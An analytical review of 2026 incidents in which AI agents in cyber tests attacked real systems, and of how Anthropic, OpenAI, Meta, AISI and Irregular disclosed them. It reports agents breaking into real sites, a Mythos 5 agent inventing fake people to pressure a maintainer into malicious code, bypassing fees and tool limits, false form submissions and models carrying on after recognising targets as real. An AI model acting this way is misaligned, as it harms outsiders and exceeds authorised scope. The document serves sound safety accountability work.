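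Other testers can apply this list directly, which makes the August post more useful to them than the July report. The third item has good support, since two of the four incidents began after the practice target stopped working, and impossible tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face breach. The fourth may be weaker than it looks. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with a reminder of the scope, the model stopped 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. The original run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A limit set at the start, before the model has committed to a plan, might hold better, but these replays didn't test that.

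### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is a failure of the model itself to behave as its developer intended. Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It acknowledged that the distinction wasn't sharp and that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour.

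The July report contained evidence against this reading. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then dismissed that possibility. Mowshowitz concluded from these facts that the important failure was alignment. In his view, a model fails as soon as it attacks something it should know is real, and Claude should have alerted Anthropic. He also criticised both labs for not having their models try to escape the sandbox before the tests began, a check that Anthropic's August practices include.

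On 31 August Anthropic changed its position and attributed the incidents to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. TechSpot mocked the post as "classic corpo-speak". The language was cautious, and Anthropic didn't mention that it was revising what it had written a month earlier.

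On 9 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose quickly. The admission is welcome, though the explanation is only partly convincing. Speed can excuse an incomplete analysis, but Anthropic could have published the same facts on the same day and left the question of alignment open.

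The new evidence against Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified only 1 per cent as real. In another experiment, Anthropic edited the record to make the internet look more obviously real. At one key moment, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped in most replays when the record included an explicit statement that the system was live.

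The July explanation fits Opus 4.7 somewhat better. The model identified the company as real but treated it as covered by the exercise. It touched the company's systems in about 69 per cent of replays. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut that to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero, so better instructions might well have prevented that incident.

Both kinds of failure were present, and which one deserves more attention depends on what a reader wants to fix. BTW Media argued that Anthropic should decide whether to restart its tests based on whether the network controls contain the models, rather than whether a model can work out that a system is real. This is right for preventing another accident in a test, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But customers use these models outside sandboxes,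 where the model's judgement matters much more. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

The September assessment also disclosed that Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises meant to teach the model to respect limits. Anthropic released the version without these exercises because employees found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. The company now calls this a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

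### The comparison with OpenAI

Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own case differed. Claude had gone through an open connection, while OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The distinction is accurate, but it also means that OpenAI had at least put up a barrier. Willison called Anthropic's incidents "less impressive" than OpenAI's and described the two disclosures as "something of a pattern".

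Anthropic also stressed that it had found the incidents through a "proactive review". That is fair, and few companies would have searched, although a competitor's accident prompted the review. It added that the victims had detected nothing, which does not count in Anthropic's favor. They depended entirely on Anthropic to tell them. An article archived by the AI Incident Database made a more useful comparison with Hugging Face, which had caught and contained its intruder without help.

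In July, Anthropic said the newest model had stopped once it realised its target was real, and cited this as a reason for "cautious optimism". Later evidence has weakened this claim more than any other. Anthropic replayed that moment many times for the September assessment, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but Anthropic now accepts that the original outcome may have been lucky.

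Not everyone accepted that Anthropic made these disclosures in good faith. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security firm ImmuniWeb, warned in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent* that AI vendors who use such incidents for marketing are "playing with fire", since a victim could file a criminal complaint. A company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to disclose a fourth victim and issue a retraction in September, though parts of the July comparison read like an effort to look better than a rival.

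### The review by METR

In July Anthropic was "in dialogue" with METR about an independent review, and on 31 August it was still planning one. By 9 September the two had signed an eight-week agreement with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can question employees, who may share confidential information with it. These terms are broader than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation.

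METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR report on Anthropic published on 5 November, but that report covers the company's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents. For now, nearly all the evidence about why the models behaved as they did comes from Anthropic's own experiments, in which language models graded many of the results. Outsiders can check the Mythos 5 case against the published transcript, but they have no such record for the other three.

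## Incidents at outside testers: the UK AI Security Institute, Irregular and Meta

Anthropic could find its own incidents because it had kept the transcripts, even though Irregular had built the tests. Developers often give an outside tester access to a model, and the tester supplies the practice network and the instructions.

In the summer of 2026, models attacked third parties during tests run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular. AISI discovered the problem on its own and published a long report a week later. Irregular learned of its problem from Anthropic and published its own account only after its customers had commented.

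### AISI's week

On 25 July, AISI began an evaluation comparing two versions of a cyber range, a simulated network. It ran seven models through them 122 times in total. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, AISI also suspended access to four models across the organisation, including two that had done nothing wrong.

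The response to the alert was fast, but by then the agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. The alert came from AISI's general monitoring, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. AISI volunteered this in its public post. It also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as the models improved. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the summer's incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

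AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent invented several people and used them to pressure the person who maintains an open-source project to accept malicious changes to its code.

AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs went as intended, which is true of the 122 runs together. Two models misbehaved. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere, because some agents found accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left behind, and because AISI had given some agents a faulty prompt. AISI published enough data for readers to calculate the rates, which OpenAI and Meta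 did not do for their models' tests at Irregular.

### What the AISI report contains

AISI published its post on 4 August with a technical report, which is 35 pages long according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database lists the report's number as INC-2026-07-28-01. The number was useful because journalists regularly confused incidents with one another that month.

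The report goes through the agents' actions in detail, with summarised excerpts of their reasoning. For the worst case it includes a timeline of about 34 hours, which Willison (2026) reproduced with a recommendation to read the whole document. It also covers AISI's response, the likely causes and the changes that AISI is making. Pignati (2026), in *Not an Isolated Case*, lists the five factors that AISI thought might have contributed:

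- AISI had given the agents open internet access.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.
- Nobody reviewed the agents' actions before they took effect.
- In several runs, the prompt wrongly put the intended way into the network out of bounds.
- The prompts never told the agents what they must not do on the internet, such as deceiving real people.

All five were AISI's own choices or mistakes, so it could hardly be accused of shifting blame to the developers. But they don't fully explain why a model would invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI acknowledged this, at least for the faulty prompt, writing that some agents behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

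AISI judged the severity of each action by its potential to cause real-world harm. Its post describes the four most significant kinds of behaviour, starting with the attack on the open-source project. Grading by potential harm is better than grading by outcome, since the outcome depended largely on other people's caution. According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, early versions of the malicious code could have compromised developers or users if the maintainer had accepted it and someone had run it. The final version would not have worked outside the test network. Every version failed, so grading by outcome would have treated them as equally harmless.

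AISI found no real-world harm, but its post mentions that some actions had "a limited real-world effect" and leaves the details to the technical report. According to Chaos Labs, the agents' code had run briefly in an isolated environment belonging to a member of the public, and in at least 53 isolated environments at GitHub. GitHub builds those environments to handle untrusted code, so it is plausible that nothing was damaged.

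The agents also took up people's time and caused at least one person some distress. Reuters later identified the member of the public who had warned the maintainer about the code as Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. SC Media reports that Demir didn't realise the two accounts arguing with him belonged to an AI agent, and that he began to doubt his own conclusions. Near the top of its post, AISI credits the maintainer with catching the malicious code, so a reader who stopped there would not know that an outsider had warned the maintainer.

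In the technical report, AISI replaced the names of the people involved with labels, such as "PERSON_C" for Demir. That was considerate, but AISI also replaced the names of the agent's fake accounts, which other maintainers could have searched for in their own projects. Withholding the account names probably did little damage, because AISI and GitHub notified the users whom the model had contacted.

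AISI also wrote that its evidence about what the agents believed was mixed, and that it couldn't be certain when an agent understood that its actions were real. Five days earlier, Anthropic had written that its models took the real systems for part of an exercise, a claim it withdrew in September. Pignati takes a firmer view than AISI and points to passages in which the agent recognised that its targets were real and carried on. But he also relays a warning from the report that in long runs, an AI model periodically condenses the agent's earlier reasoning to save space. In the process, a suspicion that someone is real can become a firm statement that they are part of the simulation, so readers should be cautious about such passages.

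### When the developers heard

Besides GitHub, AISI contacted the maintainer and Demir. Its post doesn't give the date it told either developer. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that it heard on 3 August, six days after AISI detected the activity and one day before both reports were published.

OpenAI could have done little to limit the damage in those six days, since AISI had already stopped the tests. However, developers supply the same models, with similar safeguards removed, to other testers, and an earlier warning would have let OpenAI ask them to check their internet access and monitoring. A government body that tests companies' models has good reason not to give those companies weeks to comment on a critical report. But AISI could have sent a two-line warning on 28 July and still withheld its findings until August.

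OpenAI's post describes the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI's post counts but does not describe. In one, the model used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public view. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although there is no evidence that anyone connected to it. OpenAI also explains that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The prompt did not, however, limit their use of the internet.

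Anthropic's model took most of the actions, but Anthropic has published less about them. In September Anthropic wrote that it planned to assess the transcripts from AISI's test the same way it had assessed those from its own four incidents. AISI also intended to have METR review the incident, and in August the two were still working out the scope of the review.

AISI was less forthcoming with the press. It declined interview requests from Scientific American, and the British government did not make its staff available either. But a spokesperson later confirmed to The Record that AISI had notified the affected people and platforms (*Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*).

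### Irregular and its customers

Irregular, founded in 2023, has about 45 employees and raised roughly $80 million, according to Frenkel's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* The company tests new models for several of the largest developers before release, usually within two or three days. A mistake in its set-up could therefore affect competing companies that would not normally tell each other about their problems.

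Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, and says it had fixed the fault by the time Anthropic published. OpenAI learned of its own incident because a competitor had searched its records. The date Irregular told Meta isn't public.

OpenAI waited another six days to publish, and described the Irregular incident in the second half of its post about AISI. The title mentions "third-party cyber evaluations" but not that a model had broken into a real website. The post says that, as in Anthropic's case, the tests were online by mistake and a fictional target shared its name with a real site. The model exploited a basic weakness in that site, then found and used credentials to operate it.

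OpenAI named the model in AISI's test, which AISI was naming anyway, but not the one in Irregular's. It didn't give the date of Irregular's test or the number of runs. It wrote that Irregular had found no impact "beyond the affected site's own data", which implies that the model affected that data, but OpenAI didn't explain how. It also stated as fact that the model had mistaken the site for part of the simulation. Anthropic had retracted a similar claim, so OpenAI should show its evidence.

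The three developers' models seem to have attacked the same company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that different models targeted the real domain and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. Meta likewise said its model had broken into a company whose website used the fictitious target's name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If it was the same company, each developer could describe only its own model's part in the attack. To repair its systems, the company would need to know what all of the models had done and when, and only Irregular could have compiled that list.

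OpenAI and Irregular both say the affected parties have received notices, but neither says who sent them. The company may have received one complete notice, three partial ones, or only Anthropic's.

### Meta's statement

On 5 August The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached an unidentified company and altered its internal systems. Meta had not disclosed an incident before the report, but confirmed one later that day. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) quotes Meta's statement that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as other companies' models had. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said it was investigating.

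The statement confirms that a break-in happened and that Irregular was involved. It doesn't name the model or address the most serious part of the report, that the model had altered the victim's systems. The AI Incident Database still lists the model's identity as reported but not confirmed by Meta. Some coverage wrongly attributes the model's name to Meta, including Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, which also says the model "broke out", although the connection was open.

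Meta promised to "issue a full retrospective once we have all the facts", Frenkel reported later that month, but it does not appear to have done so. A short first statement is reasonable when a company has just started investigating, but Meta could at least have confirmed which model was involved and said whether the victim knew about the incident. Meta was the third developer to report a problem with the same tester, and two others had already published the cause.

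*The AI safety test is becoming a safety risk* reports that a model from another developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has since been involved in an incident during cyber testing. The article notes that several organisations had run the tests in question, so the problem goes well beyond Irregular's error.

### Irregular's own account

Irregular published its account on a Friday in mid-August. It said it had waited until all the relevant customers had commented publicly, "out of respect for their respective processes", but it still did not name them. Waiting is understandable for a company that depends on a few large clients, but it meant that the organisation with the broadest view of the incidents published last.

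The post explains the error better than any of the developers' accounts. Irregular had designed a scenario in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Its engineers made up a name for the company without noticing that a little-known real domain had the same name. The instructions gave the correct internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation, but a handful targeted the real domain, often after hundreds of steps. Irregular also points out that nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, so ordinary security tools raise alarms constantly and can't pick out the one attack on a real target.

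Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, was more critical, telling The Record that there was "a lot of marketing spin" in Irregular's post. His best objection was to Irregular's claim that all the disclosures described the same underlying issue, from a single evaluation scenario, and were "not materially separate incidents". Woodward answered that a shared root cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident. Anthropic alone had already described three, and Irregular's post discusses only the one with the matching name.

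Irregular gave one figure, saying that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But it didn't say how many simulations it had run, so readers can't work out how many incidents there were. It had earlier declined to say whether any other customers were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Anthropic's fourth incident also occurred in Irregular's tests, and Anthropic found it through its own search, not through the audit that Irregular had said was under way.

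Woodward also noticed that the post gives three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, the obscurity of the real domain, and the possibility that someone registers a domain after a test is designed. The post doesn't say which one applied here. Irregular's proposed remedy, continually rechecking names, would mainly help with the third.

Irregular's statement that it found "no evidence of a customer's systems being breached" could also easily mislead a hurried reader. Irregular's customers are the AI developers, not the organisations whose systems the models breached.

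Irregular stated twice in its post that affected third parties had been notified, although The Record reported that the post didn't say whether they had. A fairer criticism is that Irregular didn't say who notified them or when.

Irregular was also inconsistent about the models. In its post, the company argued that the victim's security was so weak that the incident reveals nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour. Yet its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Frenkel that the models had made the situation worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Lahav's account suits Irregular, while the one in the post suits its customers. The company didn't publish any transcripts that would help readers judge which is right.

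Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and it plans to document each test's set-up with the customer. According to a source quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new process. On 5 August, a spokesperson said Irregular would publish a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, and the post repeated this promise. OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular set no publication date, and it is unclear whether the paper has come out.

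### A report, a post and a statement

| | AISI's report, 4 August | OpenAI's post on Irregular's test, 4 August | Meta's statement, 5 August | Irregular's post, mid-August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Scale | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | One website, no number of runs | One outside service | "A handful" of cases, no total |
| Dates | Start, detection and containment | When Irregular told OpenAI | None | Only that of Anthropic's disclosure |
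| What happened to outsiders | Described action by action | Site exploited, credentials used | Vulnerability exploited | Credentials taken, database entered |
| Who notified them | AISI, partly with GitHub | Not specified | No mention | Not specified |
| Promised next | METR review, audit of past tests | Review of its outside testing | Full retrospective | White paper |

AISI's report is easily the best of the four, partly because AISI had an easier task. It owned the test, held all the records and had no customers to protect. It doesn't sell models, and a finding that a company's model behaved badly supports the case for its own work. The worst attempts in its test also failed, whereas at least one of Irregular's victims lost data. OpenAI and Meta were reporting successful break-ins, relying partly on information from a contractor.

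That doesn't excuse the missing model names. OpenAI and Meta knew which of their models Irregular had been testing. The number of runs and the dates of the tests should also have been easy to find in their records or Irregular's.

The scattered accounts also caused confusion. Frenkel, in The New York Times, described the Hugging Face breach as one of the incidents in Irregular's tests, although OpenAI had run that evaluation itself. OpenAI had noted in its August post that the incidents were separate. A single joint account of the Irregular incidents, listing every affected customer, would have made the mistake less likely.

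### Who should give the public account

AISI chose the task, the internet access and the monitoring, and the developers had no part in running the test. Risky Bulletin noted that OpenAI and Anthropic took no blame for what happened, and argued that they were right not to. That seems fair as far as the set-up goes, but the developers trained the models, and only they can investigate that training. AISI could tell the public what Mythos 5 did, but an explanation of why has to come mainly from Anthropic. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour was appearing in several developers' models, even though preventing it is worth billions of dollars to the companies.

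Responsibility is harder to divide in Irregular's case. Irregular left the connection open and chose the name. The developers hired Irregular, supplied models with reduced safeguards, and apparently didn't check that the test was offline. Blaming the misconfiguration suits the developers because it draws attention away from their models, and it suits Irregular fairly well because a misconfiguration is easy to fix. Neither side had much incentive to ask in public why the models attacked a real company. Of the four companies, only Anthropic examined the question in any depth.

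Whoever commissions a test should by default give the public an account of it. AISI would do this for its own evaluations, and the developer would do it when it hires a contractor. The developer chooses to have the test done, benefits from the results, and has more money and staff for an investigation than a company of 45 people. The public also knows its name. A customer of Meta has no relationship with Irregular and shouldn't have to read a contractor's blog to learn what Meta's model did. Anthropic came close to this standard in July when it took responsibility for the fixes despite Irregular's part in the error.

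The default is weak when one contractor's mistake affects several developers, because each can report only its own share. The contractor then has to disclose how many customers and outside organisations were affected, over what period, and whether it has checked all its records, because nobody else can. Irregular may have confidentiality agreements that prevent it from naming customers, but it could publish those totals without identifying anyone. A developer could require this in the contract before the next test.

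One party also needs to be responsible for sending the victim a complete account of what every model did in its systems. OpenAI has promised to agree clearer notification and escalation procedures with its testers, and Irregular wants rules for sharing transcripts in place before an incident. Both would help if the agreement between developer and tester assigned that responsibility. The agreement could also give the tester a deadline of a day or two to warn its other customers. Irregular warned OpenAI within that time in July.

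## Incidents reported late: government websites in the United States and Australia

In autumn 2026 the main complaint about disclosures was that they came late, and it came from governments. Critics of the summer's disclosures had mostly complained about missing details. In October Anthropic told the US State Department about visa applications that a model had filed, most of them more than thirteen months earlier. The same week it told Philadelphia's police about a false murder tip from July. OpenAI had waited until September to tell an Australian agency about a June break-in.

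### Anthropic's report of 9 October

When Anthropic extended its search of test records to tests that use the live internet on purpose, it looked first for anything as serious as the summer's break-ins. It found nothing, and then looked for milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the results into four groups:

- running commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw
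- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- getting round a token or a fee to reach data
- getting round limits on Claude's own tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic wrote that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and acknowledged that this meant giving less detail about each case. The risk of exposing weaknesses is a good reason to withhold the name of an organisation that has a flaw to fix, but a poor one when the model only filled in a public form.

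An Anthropic model filed 19 applications for nonimmigrant visas on the State Department's live website in August 2025 and one more in May 2026, according to a department official cited in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The official said Anthropic told the department about the applications on Thursday 8 October, the day before it made them public. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that the applications were incomplete and that the department had processed none of them.

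According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic's report describes an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy. This may be the visa case, but Anthropic didn't identify the agency, so nobody could have learned from the report alone that the State Department had received 20 visa applications from an AI model.

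The murder tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved killing and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. The website's spam filter stopped the message before any investigator saw it. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

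Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks Claude was producing sample text and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, though it said further analysis might change its view. It was more careful here than in its July report, where it was too sure of what its models believed.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), the police said that Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, notified them on 7 October and met them the next day. ITmedia dates the notice to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks, but it may be treating the meeting as the notice. The police published their statement on the morning of 9 October, and Anthropic mentioned it in its own report later that day.

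The tip was 81 days old when the police heard about it, and Anthropic had known about it for nine days. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable, although the delay was closer to three months.

### Which events were cyber incidents

The visa applications and the murder tip, the two events that made the headlines, were submitted through forms that anyone could use. Neither the department nor the police found a break-in, so these were not cyberattacks. But false submissions waste officials' time, and a made-up sighting could direct suspicion at an innocent person. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that knowingly giving police a false report is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, though the law refers to "a person".

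The clearest cyber incident in the report got much less attention. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's website and used it without permission to run the calculation on the server. A criminal could have used the same flaw for something worse.

The cases involving fees are borderline. Claude Mythos 5 obtained data from a local government's property map and a state agency's database without paying. The data was public, but the model still bypassed a restriction. The second case occurred while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, so better-designed tests would not have prevented it. The fourth group mainly concerns Anthropic because the models evaded the company's own limits.

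Anthropic judged that all these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the summer's break-ins. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a harsher statement from the White House's new Super Intelligence Force about the "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" is too strong a word for incomplete forms that a model submitted during a test. But Anthropic can't take much credit for the low impact of the murder tip, because the spam filter stopped the tip.

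### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI's Australian case was clearly a cyber incident. In an internal test, an agent was assigned to research public spending on medicines. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent broke into the server behind it. The break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was early on 19 June in Australia.

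Much of what followed became public only on 23 November, when the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence, in Australian time:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the break-in internally by this date |
| 10 September | At 2.42 am, OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
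| 11 September | Staff read the email in the afternoon, almost 36 hours later |
| 14 September | Staff begin checking whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | They confirm it and take the portal offline at 6 pm |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the incident |
| 22 September | Officials and OpenAI hold a technical meeting |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the break-in |

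OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public. The email described how the agent had got in and said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

The part about credentials turned out to be wrong. In an apology published on 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the model had "retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics" (quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*). The company still had no evidence that the agent had reached medical records.

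This was a serious mistake to make in a first notice, because an agency told that an intruder has not taken credentials has little reason to replace them quickly. An 18 September briefing for the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, repeated the error, stating that there was no evidence of access to credentials. Gallagher later said that the agent's full conduct had been unclear until the technical meeting on 22 September, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thủ tướng Australia cảnh cáo OpenAI sau vụ thâm nhập dữ liệu*.

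Some press coverage overstated the severity of the break-in. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the portal holds no individual private or financial data, but Smalley and Greig (2026) described it as containing private information in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. The information the agent saw included unpublished aggregate statistics.

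The number of websites involved kept growing. Albanese named three besides the Medicare portal, those of the Institute of Health and Welfare, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agents' use of these sites appeared "entirely normal", with access only to public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His description now seems too favourable in the Institute's case, since the November papers describe a failed attempt to get non-public data. In October, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentioned an OpenAI notice about a sixth Australian government site.

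The government was partly responsible for the public's wait. It had the email for two weeks before Albanese's announcement, and some officials wanted to control when the news came out. OpenAI had just disclosed six other incidents, and on 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff asked whether this one would be next. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia replied by text that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". A short embargo makes sense while an agency is fixing a flaw, but the portal had been offline for three days by then.

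### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI. He began by apologizing and said that the models' access to the websites "should not have happened" and that OpenAI should have handled its response better.

Kwon accepted that OpenAI had made a mistake by not contacting the government directly as soon as it found the incident. He explained that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had looked for technical counterparts (Dar, 2026, *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'*). He said the company had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

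OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to send them regular updates. It was also reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025 for other breaches.

Anthropic attended the same hearing and said that its own review had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. By then it had known about the Philadelphia tip for about a week and hadn't yet told the police. That doesn't make its answer false, because the answer concerned only Australia. But the committee was investigating late notice, and a fuller answer would have mentioned that Anthropic still had notices to send.

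### Testing the reasons for delay

The companies attributed the delays to late discovery, uncertainty about an incident's severity, and unfinished investigations. Kwon also cited confusion over whom to contact. The dates support some of these reasons much better than others.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer found it | When it told the agency | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
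| 19 visa applications | August 2025 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9–10 October 2026 |
| One further visa application | May 2026 | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 9–10 October 2026 |
| False murder tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 | 9 October 2026 |
| Medicare break-in | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | 10 September 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

Most of the reporting delays came from late discovery, which accounts for 72 of the 81 days in Philadelphia, more than a year for the first visa applications, and up to 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and OpenAI's email. Both companies found these events because they looked for them. Services Australia hadn't detected the Medicare break-in.

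However, the companies had also decided how closely to watch their models. Anthropic had mostly reviewed samples of transcripts after its tests, and OpenAI searched its old runs only after the Hugging Face breach. A check in August 2025 might have prevented the visa application of May 2026. Anthropic told police that it shut down the automated test that produced the murder tip after finding the tip, so the test apparently stayed in use for ten more weeks. Anthropic was right to search for the most serious incidents first, but that only partly excuses the company, because it could have monitored tests on live websites as they ran.

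Uncertainty about severity is a weaker excuse. ITPro reports that OpenAI told the Australian government it had spent the time between discovering the incident and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". That took at least 29 days, and its email was still wrong about the credentials. Services Australia, which had the server and its logs, confirmed the flaw the day after it started checking. If OpenAI had asked the agency for help in August, it would probably have had a better answer sooner.

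The severity of the murder tip also depended on whether an investigator had read it, which Anthropic couldn't see. Nine days is not a scandalous delay, but Anthropic needed to check very little before it could warn the police, because it had the text of the tip and knew which website had received it.

The most serious consequence of the delay in reporting the Medicare incident was that the flaw OpenAI's agent had used remained open to others. The agent had needed no account or password to exploit it, so anyone else who found it between June and 15 September could have done the same. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the flaw and Services Australia did not. Services Australia rated the incident's impact as low, and Marles called it "relatively minor", but those ratings describe what the agent did. They don't cover the risk that someone else would exploit the flaw, which existed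 whether or not the agent had seen anything sensitive.

Still, OpenAI had reason to do some checking first. It was reviewing billions of runs, and reporting every odd website visit would have overwhelmed agencies with false alarms. Even this genuine report took Services Australia several days to handle. A few days of checking would have been reasonable, and OpenAI could have labelled uncertain findings as unconfirmed.

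The continuing investigation is the least convincing reason for the delay, because OpenAI sent its email long before the investigation ended. OpenAI was still looking for other breaches in October. In July, it had also warned JFrog and Hugging Face within about a day, before finishing its investigation.

Those July examples also undermine Kwon's account, which explains why OpenAI wrote to a technical inbox but not why it took a month to do so. If staff had treated the Medicare case as purely technical, they should have reported the flaw as quickly as they reported JFrog's.

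OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that Services Australia checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. This added about a day and a half to the delay, far less than the month that passed before OpenAI wrote. Albanese called the manner of the notice unacceptable. That is slightly harsh, since an outside researcher who found the same flaw would have been right to use that address. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model, and its Australian team could have telephoned the agency.

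### Further cases

The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that OpenAI disclosed unexpected interactions between its agents and other US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce separately recorded a crude, failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents that it thought were connected to OpenAI. The Insider doesn't report when OpenAI told any of these agencies, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI had become faster at notifying them. Transluce's finding shows that outsiders can sometimes spot such activity, which gives developers another reason to report it promptly.

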